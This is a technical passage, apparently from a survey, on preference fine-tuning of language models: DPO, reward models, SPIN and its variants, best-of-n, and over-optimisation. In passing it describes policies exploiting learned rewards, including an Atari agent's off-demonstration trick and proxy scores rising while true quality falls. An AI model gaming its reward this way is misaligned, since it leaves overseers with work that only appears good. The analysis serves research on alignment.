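Suppose y wins all 100 of its comparisons with y′. The likelihood of this record is σ(Δ)^100, where Δ is the reward gap. This likelihood keeps rising as Δ grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. The record still gives a lower bound. A response with a win probability of 0.9705 would have a 5% chance of winning all 100, so with 95% confidence the gap is at least 3.5. Raising this bound to 5.8 would take 1,000 straight wins, and raising it to 8.1 would take 10,000.

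The statistical information about Δ in one comparison is σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)). This is also the slope of the win rate with respect to Δ, so the information falls as the win rate saturates. The next table shows how quickly it falls.

| True gap | Win probability | Information, relative to parity | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.25 | Chance of 100 wins in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 64 | almost 0 |
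| 2 | 0.881 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.000003 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1/14 | 906 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 1/746 | 47,700 | 0.97 |

A perfect record is about six times as likely at a gap of 8 as at a gap of 4, so it is some evidence for the larger gap. It is only 1.03 times as likely at a gap of 12 as at 8, so it hardly distinguishes those two. Taking log-odds removed the ceiling from the objective, but the same flat stretch of the logistic curve now limits what the data can show.

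Intermediate responses greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed to estimate a large reward gap. If responses with rewards 2, 4 and 6 are available, a developer can estimate the four gaps of 2 between rewards 0 and 8 and add them up. For a standard error of 0.25, this takes about 2,400 comparisons in total, compared with 47,700 if the responses with rewards 0 and 8 are compared directly. A fixed dataset allows this only if μ produces responses at each level, and the chain of comparisons ends at the best response in the data.

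Reward models pool evidence across prompts, so they don't need hundreds of judgments on each pair. But pooling can still leave the size of reward differences undetermined. If some feature separates every chosen response from its rejected partner, putting more weight on that feature always lowers the loss, so the data place no upper limit on the weight.

### Overfitting and the KL penalty

An overestimated gap also weakens the KL penalty. The optimal policy multiplies π_ref's odds by e^(Δ/β), so doubling every fitted gap has the same effect as halving β. In the extreme case, the example from Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, one response always wins, so the gap is infinite and the penalty has no effect.

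They argue that RLHF often works despite this because its reward models underfit. Developers regularise the reward model, discouraging extreme values during training, so it never reaches the infinite rewards that would fit the data best. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

The drawback of this protection is that the strength of the regularisation determines the size of the gap. If we add a penalty of λΔ²/2 to the total loss for the same 100 straight wins, the fitted gap is 3.4 for λ = 1, 5.2 for λ = 0.1 and 7.2 for λ = 0.01. At β = 1, the policy's odds of giving the better response rise by factors of 29, 190 and 1,380, respectively. All three gaps come from the same data, so the comparisons don't determine how much better the response is.

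### Flattening the reward on purpose

Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward can tell an excellent response from a slightly better one, and they remove most of the incentive to try. They call a response good if it would beat a chosen reference response, and they aim for a policy that samples from π_ref's responses conditional on their being good. The KL-penalised objective yields this policy if the reward r is replaced by

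u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the reward of the reference response. This is the logarithm of the probability of beating that response. It rises almost in step with r far below the reference level, half as fast at that level, and hardly at all far above it. With r_ref at 0 and β = 1, the optimum favours reward 8 over reward 4 by a factor of 1.02. With r_ref at 4 the factor is 2.0, and with r_ref at 8 it is 28. The transformation therefore deliberately restores an opponent that the algebra had removed.

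To test the transformed reward, Wang and colleagues trained a small Google language model to be helpful or harmless, using a reward model with 220 million parameters. For helpfulness, they set r_ref to the 85th percentile of the rewards for the starting model's responses to each prompt. For harmlessness, they based it on stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". At every distance from the starting model, training on the transformed reward gave a higher win rate against that model than training on the raw reward, as measured by two separate judge models. It also reduced how often answers were formatted as lists or told users to consult a professional, both of which the raw reward had encouraged.

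The unknown constant matters in practice. In one of the paper's control experiments, setting r_ref to 0 on every prompt produced a worse policy than using the raw reward. Zero has no fixed meaning on the reward scale, so the curve could flatten too early on one prompt and have no effect on another.

These results support flattening the reward when the reward model is weak, as a model of this size probably is. They don't show that gains above the reference level are worthless. A policy that passes that level would need a higher r_ref to keep improving.

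### Learning from ranked failures

The third premise concerns responses that no judge has compared. The best-known evidence that a reward can be right about such responses comes from video games and simulated robots. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. For each of eight Atari games, they recorded 12 playthroughs by a partly trained player and ranked them by score. They then trained a neural network, with the on-screen score hidden, to give higher total reward to clips from higher-ranked playthroughs. Finally, they trained a new player for 50 million frames using only the learned reward.

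| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. These figures somewhat overstate its typical performance, since each is the best average among three training runs. Still, one of the two imitation methods tested for comparison scored below the average demonstration in every game, and the other exceeded it only in Space Invaders. Paid workers' rankings of the same demonstrations agreed with the true scores on only 63% to 88% of pairs, yet T-REX trained on these rankings beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

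Brown and colleagues also compared the learned reward with the true score on play much better than any demonstration. It tracked the true score well in five of the eight games. In Pong it came to give higher values to long games without a decisive result, and in Hero the player scored nothing. A high score doesn't prove that the reward was accurate, since the very high Q*bert score came from a reward that extrapolated poorly. The player there found a repeatable trick, absent from the demonstrations, for luring an enemy off the edge of the board.

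T-REX shows that fixed comparisons can produce a policy better than everything compared. It is less clear how far this result applies to language models. T-REX adds up a reward for each moment of play, and a better game of Breakout mostly contains more of the events that already distinguished good demonstrations from bad ones, but a better answer to a question may contain something that no compared answer had.

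### When the policy outruns the reward

Language models optimised against a learned reward usually improve and then get worse, which is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and training proxy reward models on its labels. As a policy optimised against a proxy moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. At a given distance from the start, a KL penalty increased the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold score.

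For reinforcement learning, the curve has the form

R(d) = d(a − b log d), with d = √KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). If the formula held that far out, the whole gain would be gone at e times this distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO and related methods, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The decline therefore doesn't require a separate reward model.

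One cause is that the reward model learns from the starting policy's responses but then scores those of a different policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that this makes the fitted reward an inconsistent estimate for the new policy, meaning that more data from the old one wouldn't remove the error. Its remedy is to refit the reward model periodically, giving more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy is likely to write. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but reweighting can't add comparisons of responses that the old policy never produced.

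According to *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), errors about the best responses do the most damage. The paper ranks π_ref's responses from 0 to 1 and uses the rank as the reward, so the optimal policy weights a response in proportion to e^(u/β), where u is the rank the proxy gives it. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of responses gets 63% of the policy's probability and the bottom half gets 0.7%. Suppose the proxy ranks responses correctly except that it reverses the order of the top tenth. The policy's average true rank is 0.890 at β = 0.1 and rises to 0.925 at β = 0.04, but it falls back to 0.910 at β = 0.01, where a perfect proxy would give 0.990. Reversing the bottom tenth instead would make almost no difference. A weak comparison distribution makes this problem worse because it seldom produces excellent responses, and comparisons drawn from it carry little information about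 the gaps in quality between them.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether refining a reward with better comparisons improves the trained policy. Their reward was a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt that a language model checks one by one. They refined it by asking another model what distinguished two responses. On health questions, the trained policy's win rate against a stronger model was 22.4% when the rubric came from a pair of good responses, 26.5% when it came from a pair of great ones, and 34.4% when it came from four varied pairs of great ones. The order was the same for general and financial prompts. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which removes one source of disagreement but may also bias the results towards policies whose responses GPT-4.1 tends to rate highly.

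However, rubrics don't prevent over-optimisation. In a medical experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the gold score on questions unlike those in training peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

A change in the policy doesn't by itself make a reward unreliable. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model estimated the probability that each of a small language model's answers was correct. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy, with no sign that the policy was exploiting the judge. These tasks had an answer key, though, and no answer could be better than a correct one, so the judge never had to estimate how much better one excellent response was than another.

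Tests on new datasets give mixed results. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from a weaker model and tested them on other, broadly similar preference datasets. Their method, which keeps the model's internal representations close to the originals, generally transferred better than the alternatives. But one model that beat its weak teacher by 0.33 percentage points on the training dataset's test questions fell 2.61 points below it on another dataset. The datasets differ in prompts, style and annotators, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of better responses.

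### How slowly more comparisons help

If comparisons reveal nothing about responses outside the data, there is a strict limit on what a policy can gain from them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive it from a simple model in which each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation s. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. All the others have average expected reward, so the most the data can do is identify the best of those 2M. Combining this with a cap K on the KL divergence gives

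gain over the starting policy ≤ s √( 2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} ),

where p is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. At p = 1 and with no effective cap on divergence, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations. Increasing the number to 300,000 raises the limit only to 5.2. The formula also implies that the KL allowance should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

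Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, then trained much smaller reward models on the labels. They used each small model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. The highest gold score grew roughly as √(log M), with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest reward model. For that model, growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well (0.990), but growth proportional to M fitted poorly (0.571).

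Quality kept rising with more fixed comparisons, but each gain required many times more data. All the candidate responses came from the starting policy, so the experiment measures how well a reward model selects among them, not whether the model could guide a policy to a new kind of response. The independence assumption also rules out the kind of generalisation that T-REX relied on.

### What cautious methods can guarantee

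Some methods address these errors by relying less on the reward where data are thin. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) show in *Sail into the Headwind* why a KL penalty isn't enough. A poor response that appears in only one comparison may win it by luck, since a response one point worse than its opponent still wins 27% of the time. They construct cases with three responses in which such luck leads DPO, IPO and other methods to lose more than 0.15 of reward (on a scale from 0 to 1) with a probability of at least about 10%, however large the dataset. A good but rarely compared response can also lose by chance, and training then makes the policy stop producing it.

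The POWER method guards against choosing a policy that scores well only by chance, by judging each policy under an unfavourable reward function that still fits the comparisons well. Where comparisons are sparse, a much lower reward fits equally well, so responses there add little to the policy's estimated value. More data leave fewer reward functions that fit, which limits how far the estimate can fall. In practice, POWER resembles DPO with an adjustment for response length and an added term that raises the probability of the chosen responses. A second component, dynamic labels, addresses the opposite error by keeping the model close to its original preferences on rarely compared pairs.

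POWER's guarantee bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of any other policy π. The bound shrinks as 1/√N with N comparisons and grows with a coefficient that measures how poorly the data cover π. If the coefficient is infinite, the guarantee doesn't apply. The learned policy can still improve on the average response. For example, if μ produces A and B half the time each and B is better, "always answer B" is well covered and beats μ, but "always answer C" isn't covered if C never appears.

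The bound also contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where R is the range of possible rewards. This factor is about 3,100 for a range of 4 and 8.9 million for a range of 8. It is a worst case, but it reflects the same difficulty as the 100 straight wins, because comparisons between responses with very different rewards carry very little information.

POWER with dynamic labels did better than DPO in all four of Rashidinejad and Tian's main set-ups. Its largest advantage in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 came when the pairs were from an existing dataset rather than from the model being trained. In that set-up, it raised the win rate from 8.0% to 31.5%, while DPO raised it to 18.5%. These results show that caution can help a policy get more out of fixed pairs, but the experiments didn't test whether a policy can go beyond what the pairs cover.

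How well a dataset covers a policy depends on the structure of the task. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, measure coverage at each step. They compare how often a policy reaches a situation and takes a particular action there with how often that combination appears in the data, and take the largest ratio. Suppose the data contain the right action half the time at each of ten steps. If earlier actions don't affect later situations, the ratio for the perfect policy is 2, even though only one recorded sequence in 1,024 is right throughout. A cautious method can then combine good steps from different sequences and beat nearly all of them. In text, each situation includes everything written so far, so the ratio is 1,024.

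Assumptions about the reward can also widen coverage. If a response's reward is the sum of separate scores for politeness and accuracy, comparisons that vary one quality at a time determine the reward of a response that combines the best of both, even if no judge saw it. POWER's coefficient accounts for this because it depends on the set of reward functions considered. The guarantee can then extend beyond the compared responses, but it fails if the assumed form of the reward is wrong.

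## Training targets that are reached by matching the reference data

A policy trained with a matching objective stops improving once it reaches the quality of the reference data. Supervised fine-tuning is the clearest example. Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) is a less obvious one because it uses a preference loss.

### How self-play fine-tuning works

SPIN needs a set of prompts with one example response each, and a model that has already learned to imitate such examples. No judge takes part. Each round has three steps:

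1. The current policy, π_t, writes its own response y′ to every prompt.
2. Developers pair y′ with the example response y, and mark y as chosen and y′ as rejected without comparing them.
3. They train a new policy π on these pairs with DPO's loss, using π_t as the reference policy. The result is π_{t+1}, which writes the rejected responses in the next round.

The loss is the average of

−log σ( λ log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − λ log( π(y′ | x) / π_t(y′ | x) ) ),

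where λ plays the part of DPO's β. SPIN therefore renews only half of its data. The rejected responses change every round, but the chosen responses never do.

When Chen and colleagues kept training on the first round's pairs, most of the improvement came in the first two passes through the data. Further passes never raised the score to that of a second round with new rejected responses.

### Why training stops at the data distribution

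Suppose the policy already equals p_data, the distribution of the example responses. Then the chosen response y and the rejected response y′ come from the same distribution, so for any two responses a and b, a is chosen over b exactly as often as b is chosen over a. If a new policy makes a more likely relative to b, the loss falls on pairs where a is chosen and rises on pairs where b is chosen. Because the loss is convex, the rise is at least as large as the fall, so no change to the policy can lower the average loss.

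Now suppose that the policy differs from p_data. Chen and colleagues consider a new policy equal to p_data and ask how its loss changes as λ increases from zero. With DPO's loss, the initial slope is

−½ [ KL(p_data ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ p_data) ],

which is negative unless the two distributions agree. For a small enough λ, p_data therefore has a lower loss than π_t, and training has somewhere to go. The proof assumes that the model can represent p_data exactly.

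They also derive the exact optimum of a round:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) ( p_data(y) / π_t(y) )^(1/λ).

With exact optimisation, a single round of SPIN moves the policy to p_data at λ = 1 and only part of the way there at larger values. At smaller values the policy overshoots p_data, and the next round pushes it back. Suppose there are two possible responses, and the better one has a probability of 60% under p_data and 50% under π_t. With λ = 0.1, the value in most of the SPIN experiments, one round would raise that probability to 98%. Nearly all the rejected responses in the next round's pairs would then be the better response, and its probability would fall to almost zero. Each round multiplies the policy's error in log-odds by 1 − 1/λ, so the policy converges to p_data only if λ is above 0.5. Real training avoids these swings because it takes small steps and stops well short of each round's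 optimum.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution "inherently imposes a ceiling on the performance" of the model, and suggest changing the target during training to get past it.

The ceiling applies to responses sampled from the policy, and a developer can sometimes exceed it by always taking the policy's most probable answer. Suppose that for each question, the examples give the right answer 60% of the time and spread the other 40% evenly over forty wrong answers. A policy that matches them is right 60% of the time when it samples its answers. But its most probable answer is always the right one, so taking that answer gives a perfect score.

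### When the policy's response is the better one

Nobody compares the responses in SPIN, so its labels are correct only if the examples are in fact better. Suppose the examples consist of the earlier response B (reward 2) 90% of the time and C (reward 4) 10% of the time, while the policy already gives each half the time. The policy's expected reward is 3.0, compared with 2.2 for the examples.

Half of SPIN's pairs then contain the same response twice. Of the rest, 90% have B as chosen and C as rejected, although a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model would prefer C to B 88% of the time. At λ = 1, one exactly optimised round reduces the probability of C from 50% to 10% and the expected reward from 3.0 to 2.2. At λ = 2, the probability of C falls to 25% and the expected reward to 2.5. If the judge had labelled the same pairs, training would have moved the policy towards C.

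Because examples vary in quality, some labels can be wrong long before the policy outperforms the examples on average. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* that for some prompts the example may be no better than the model's own response, or partly worse. They warn that training can overfit to these misleading pairs and become unstable.

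A prompt in the SPIN paper shows how this could happen. The prompt is a question about which form of transport is most popular with commuters in Southampton. The example response begins with a disclaimer that it has no access to current data, then names buses. The original model gave precise percentages, probably invented. After one round of SPIN, it gave a better answer, which opened with a similar disclaimer and described the options without figures. But if a later model gave the correct current figures, SPIN would still treat its answer as worse than the example response.

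The examples in these experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo models, so the trained model could at best match the quality of another language model's answers.

### Evidence of a plateau

Chen and colleagues started from a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on UltraChat and ran four rounds with 50,000 UltraChat prompts. The next table shows the average benchmark score after each round. It also shows scores from *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) for a longer SPIN run from the same starting model and for the paper's modified method, T-SPIN. The two teams used different sets of tasks, so only the last two columns can be compared with each other.

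| Round | SPIN, six tasks | SPIN, ten tasks | T-SPIN, ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58.14 | 38.56 | 38.56 |
| 1 | 60.80 | 40.07 | 39.75 |
| 2 | 62.12 | 39.84 | 42.56 |
| 3 | 62.97 | 41.14 | 42.79 |
| 4 | 63.16 | 40.92 | 43.23 |
| 5 | – | 40.62 | 43.47 |

Matching helped while the policy was still behind its target. After two rounds, SPIN scored higher than the 61.31 reached by a model that started from the same point and was trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. Another pass of supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat lowered the starting model's score to 57.23.

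The gains in the first column shrink from 2.66 points to 0.19, as expected if the policy is approaching its target. But Chen and colleagues also cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for the last two rounds and raised λ from 0.1 to 5 in the final round. Both changes make the policy move less, so they may explain part of the slowdown. The model could still improve, since DPO on the GPT-4 pairs then raised its score from 63.16 to 64.05.

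Wang and colleagues trace SPIN's instability to what happens near the target. If the policy's response is identical to the example, the two terms in the loss cancel. The loss is then the same for every policy, and nothing holds the current one in place. (This requires identical responses. If only the distributions agree, Chen and colleagues' argument applies and staying put is still optimal.)

T-SPIN adds a third response to each pair, written by the initial model. The policy learns to rank the example above its current response, and its current response above the initial one. The second comparison still provides a signal when the first no longer does. T-SPIN also drops the reference policy from the loss, because Wang and colleagues found that nearly half of SPIN's training responses had a higher implied reward but a lower probability than their counterparts.

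T-SPIN kept improving with the same 50,000 examples and finished with a higher score than supervised fine-tuning on all 200,000 (42.01). SPIN therefore leveled off below the score that was possible with those examples. About 4.3 of T-SPIN's 4.9 points of improvement came from two of the ten tasks, following instructions and school-level mathematics.

It is unclear whether T-SPIN can train a policy to write better responses than its examples. Its extra comparison moves the policy away from the initial model even after the policy resembles the data, but nobody checks whether moving further improves the policy, and the example always ranks first. The benchmarks can't show whether the policy exceeds its examples, because they don't compare its responses with the UltraChat responses it learned from.

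### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li and colleagues explain the ceiling by recasting SPIN as adversarial imitation learning, a technique from robotics. It is a game between two players. One looks for a reward function that scores the examples above the policy's responses, and the other changes the policy to score better under that reward. In symbols, the game is

max over r, min over π: E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, y′)] − ψ(r), with y from p_data and y′ from π,

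where ψ penalises extreme rewards. Once the policy equals p_data, the first two terms cancel for every possible r. No reward function can tell the two apart, and the policy has nothing more to learn from the game.

ψ and the function applied to the gap between the two averages determine which measure of distance from p_data the game reduces. For SPIN with DPO's loss, the measure is KL divergence. Li and colleagues prove that if λ is at least 1, an exactly optimised round leaves at most 1 − 1/λ of KL(p_data ‖ π_t), so at λ = 5 each round removes at least a fifth of it. The proof doesn't cover λ = 0.1, where the exact update overshoots.

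Their own method, SPIF, replaces DPO's loss with a squared error. It trains the scaled log-ratio β log(π/π_t) towards 1/c on the examples and towards −1/c on the policy's own responses, with an extra penalty on large changes. The best reward for the first player is then

r(y) = (1/c) × ( p_data(y) − π_t(y) ) / ( p_data(y) + π_t(y) ).

SPIF's reward always lies between −1/c and 1/c, whereas SPIN's reward, log(p_data/π_t), is unbounded. With c = 2, as in the main experiments, a response 100 times as common in the examples as in the policy gets a reward of 0.49 under SPIF and 4.6 under SPIN. SPIF is more stable, but it has the same target as SPIN because both rewards are zero everywhere when the policy matches the data distribution.

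Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 UltraChat examples for three rounds. SPIF raised Qwen3-4B's average over four benchmarks from 63.2 to 66.7, compared with 64.8 for SPIN and 64.9 for supervised fine-tuning. It raised the larger Qwen3-14B's average by only 1.1 points, from 72.9 to 74.0. On the mathematics test GSM8K, it raised Qwen3-4B's score from 84.9% to 88.6%. When they extended the Qwen3-4B run to six rounds, the average levelled off after the third. They interpret this as the ceiling, though again the benchmarks don't measure how the policy's responses compared with the examples.

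### Does the ceiling apply when there is a judge?

Li and colleagues conclude that existing self-play methods in general are limited by what they imitate, including methods in which a judge compares the policy's own responses. This conclusion follows for SPIN and SPIF, because p_data never changes, but not for the methods with a judge.

One of their proofs concerns iterative DPO, which repeats DPO with fresh verdicts and uses the latest policy as the reference. Under Bradley–Terry, an exactly optimised round gives

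π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp( r(y) / β ).

Li and colleagues define a target policy proportional to exp(r(y)) and argue that every round brings the policy closer to it. Their proof relies on this target having the highest possible expected reward. In general the target doesn't, because it gives some probability to every response, including bad ones, and a policy that always gives the best response would score higher.

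The three responses with rewards 0, 2 and 4 provide a counterexample. They start with equal probabilities, and β = 1. After one round, the policy equals the supposed target and has an expected reward of 3.70. After the second, it gives the best response 98% of the time and its expected reward is 3.96. Its KL divergence from the target has risen from 0 to 0.17, which would be impossible if the proof were correct. Further rounds bring the expected reward arbitrarily close to 4.

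Another of the methods, self-play preference optimisation (SPPO), does fit the form of the game. But in Li and colleagues' derivation, both sides of the comparison are the policy's own responses, weighted on one side by how often they win and on the other by how often they lose. Both sides change whenever the policy changes, so there is no fixed distribution to match. The update stops only when every response the policy gives wins half its comparisons with the others, which under Bradley–Terry means they all have the same reward.

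Methods with a judge still have limits, because the policy has to produce a better response and the judge has to recognise that it is better. Li and colleagues' broader statement that self-play can't produce unlimited gains may well be true for these reasons, but the quality of an initial dataset doesn't set the limit for these methods.

### Imitating the winners

A matching objective can also have a target that is better than the reference distribution μ. The simplest way to get one is to sample pairs of responses from μ, have a judge choose the better response in each pair, and fine-tune the model only on the chosen responses. The target is then the distribution of chosen responses, and its win rate against μ has an exact formula.

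Take one prompt, and let w(y) again be the probability that y beats a response from μ. A response can be either member of the pair, so the winners have the distribution

π_w(y) = 2 μ(y) w(y).

These probabilities add up to 1 because the average of w over μ is ½. The win rate of π_w against μ is the average of w over the winners:

Σ π_w(y) w(y) = 2 Σ μ(y) w(y)² = 2 E[w²].

The average of a square is the variance plus the square of the average, so E[w²] = Var(w) + ¼ and

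win rate(π_w, μ) = ½ + 2 Var(w).

Zhang and Ranganath prove this result for any number of prompts, with the variance averaged over the prompts. Imitating winners therefore helps only as much as μ's responses differ in how often they win. If the responses are all equally good, the winners are no better than the losers.

For example, suppose μ gives two responses, with rewards 0 and 2, half the time each. Their values of w are 0.31 and 0.69, so the variance is 0.036 and the win rate is 0.57. A policy that always gives the better response would have a win rate of 0.69.

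Suppose there are no ties and the better response always wins. Then w(y) is the share of μ's responses that are worse than y, and it is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its variance is therefore 1/12, so the win rate is ½ + 2/12 = 2/3. This is the most that imitating winners can achieve under any preferences, because the variance is largest when every high-ranking group of responses always beats everything below it, as it does here.

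The limit is so low because w can't exceed 1, so imitating the distribution of winners can at most double the probability of any response. If μ writes an excellent response once in 1,000 attempts, the trained model will write it at most twice in 1,000.

In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments with Pythia-2.8b, models trained on winners reached about the win rate that the theorem predicts. RLHF has a much better theoretical optimum but fell well short of it. A method with a worse optimum can therefore be competitive if training reliably reaches that optimum but falls short of the better one.

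Stricter selection raises the target. A second theorem covers any rule for deciding which responses to keep:

win rate = ½ + Cov(f, w) / E[f],

where f(y) is the probability that the rule keeps y, and Cov is the covariance, which measures how far f and w rise together. With a perfect judge and a rule that keeps only the best tenth of μ's responses, the covariance is 0.045 and E[f] is 0.1. The win rate is then 0.95, but developers have to throw away nine responses out of ten.

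### The rising cost of best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling is a common form of strict selection. The model writes n responses to a prompt, and a judge or reward model picks the best. If there are no ties and the selection is always correct, the selected response beats a fresh response from μ with probability n/(n + 1). This is because the fresh response wins only if it is the best of all n + 1 responses, and each is equally likely to be the best. At n = 2 the win rate is 2/3, the same as for imitating winners, because the two procedures are identical.

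The KL divergence from μ follows from the selected response's rank u, measured from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. All n candidates have a rank below u with probability uⁿ, so the rank of the best one has density n uⁿ⁻¹. Under μ the density is 1. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The next table also gives the lead over μ in average reward, assuming that μ's rewards are normally distributed. The last column shows how much one more sample would raise the win rate.

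| n | Win rate | KL divergence from μ | Lead in reward (standard deviations) | Gain from one more sample (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 1.31 | 1.49 | 0.91 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 3.61 | 2.50 | 0.01 |

Raising the win rate from 0.80 to 0.90 takes five more samples per prompt and adds 0.67 to the KL divergence. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 takes 90 more samples and adds 2.30, for a slightly smaller gain. Raising it to 0.999 would take 900 more samples and add another 2.30, for a gain of less than one percentage point.

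Much of this slowdown occurs because the win rate cannot exceed 100%. The reward keeps growing, and increases more from 9 to 99 samples than from 4 to 9. Even so, each extra unit of KL divergence adds less reward than the one before. Best-of-n still comes fairly close to the earlier limit of √(2K) standard deviations for a KL divergence of K. At n = 99, the limit is 2.69 and best-of-n achieves 2.50.

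Sampling 99 responses to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so developers often fine-tune the model to produce the selected responses directly. This is again a matching objective, so it has a ceiling, though a higher one. With n = 4, the loss is lowest when the policy's win rate against μ is 0.80. A policy that had learned to write only responses from μ's top 1% would win 99.5% of the time, but its loss would be far worse because it would give no probability to most of the selected responses. Further training would bring its win rate back down towards 0.80. Raising n raises the target, but μ still wrote the selected responses, and they can get better than μ's best only if developers sample again from the improved policy.

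## Why gradients shrink in losses on fixed pairs

DPO training on pairs labelled by a judge can stall because the better the policy separates a chosen response from the rejected one, the less that pair changes the policy. This can happen even though, with these labels, DPO doesn't train the policy to match any distribution.

### DPO's gradient weight

DPO's loss on one pair is −log σ(βm), where m is the margin. The slope of −log σ(z) is −σ(−z), and π_ref stays fixed during training. The gradient with respect to the model's parameters is therefore

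−β σ(−βm) [ ∇log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇log π(y⁻ | x) ].

Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. The factor σ(−βm) is the pair's weight.

| Scaled margin βm | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

Rafailov and colleagues interpret the weight as a measure of how wrongly the policy's implied reward orders the pair. The weight shrinks by design, since a version of the method without it made the model degenerate.

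If the difference in brackets keeps the same length and training takes plain gradient steps, moving a pair from a scaled margin of 2 to 4 takes about six times as many steps as moving it from 0 to 2. Optimisers such as AdamW reduce this slowdown by rescaling the gradient by its recent size, but a pair at 4 still gets about one twenty-eighth the weight of a pair at 0.

Small changes in the policy can remove most of the gradient weight. With β = 0.1, a scaled margin of 2 corresponds to m = 20. Two responses of 200 tokens (words or parts of words) reach that margin if each token of the chosen response becomes about 5% more likely and each token of the rejected one about 5% less likely.

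The margin depends on the policy only through the probabilities it assigns to the two stored responses. A weight of 0.018 therefore means that the policy separates a stored pair well, but it does not measure the quality of the responses the policy now writes.

### A low loss with a poor win rate

Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons why a lower DPO loss needn't mean a higher win rate. One is that the stored pairs stay the same while the policy changes. Suppose π_ref gives response A (reward 0) a probability of 0.50, response B (reward 2) 0.45, and a useless response D (reward −2) 0.05. The only stored pair has B chosen over A. If training changes the policy's probabilities to 0.05 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.60 for D, the loss at β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.12, but the policy's win rate against π_ref also falls, from 0.50 to 0.32.

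Fresh pairs from the current policy would expose D, but DPO's loss would still measure how well the policy's probabilities predict the judge's verdicts rather than how often its responses win. Suppose B beats A 88% of the time, and π_ref gives each of them half the time. At β = 1, the loss on pairs of A and B is lowest, at 0.37, when the policy answers B 88% of the time. A policy that answers B 99.9% of the time has a higher loss, 0.82, because its probabilities overstate how often B beats A, yet it also has a higher win rate against π_ref (0.69 compared with 0.65).

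The same argument covers IPO and similar losses. Zhang and Ranganath advise developers to choose among saved versions of a model by win rate instead of loss. This is sound advice, but measuring win rate requires a judge to evaluate new responses from the policy, so it uses data beyond the fixed pairs.

In an earlier experiment, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, 2024) trained Pythia-2.8b with DPO and measured its win rate by having GPT-4 judge 500 of its responses at several points in training. They also tracked ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Both measures rose at first. Later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on held-out pairs kept falling, so this wasn't ordinary overfitting.

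The win rate in that run stayed between roughly 63% and 66%, and with 500 responses the standard error is about two points, so the decline alone is weak evidence. The effect was larger in a second experiment, in which the researchers multiplied π_ref's contribution to the loss by factors from 0 to 2 and trained a model with each. Win rates ranged from about 60% to 85%, and the models whose parameters had moved furthest won less often even though they ranked more pairs correctly.

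### IPO's finite target

On fixed pairs, IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error,

( m − 1/(2τ) )²,

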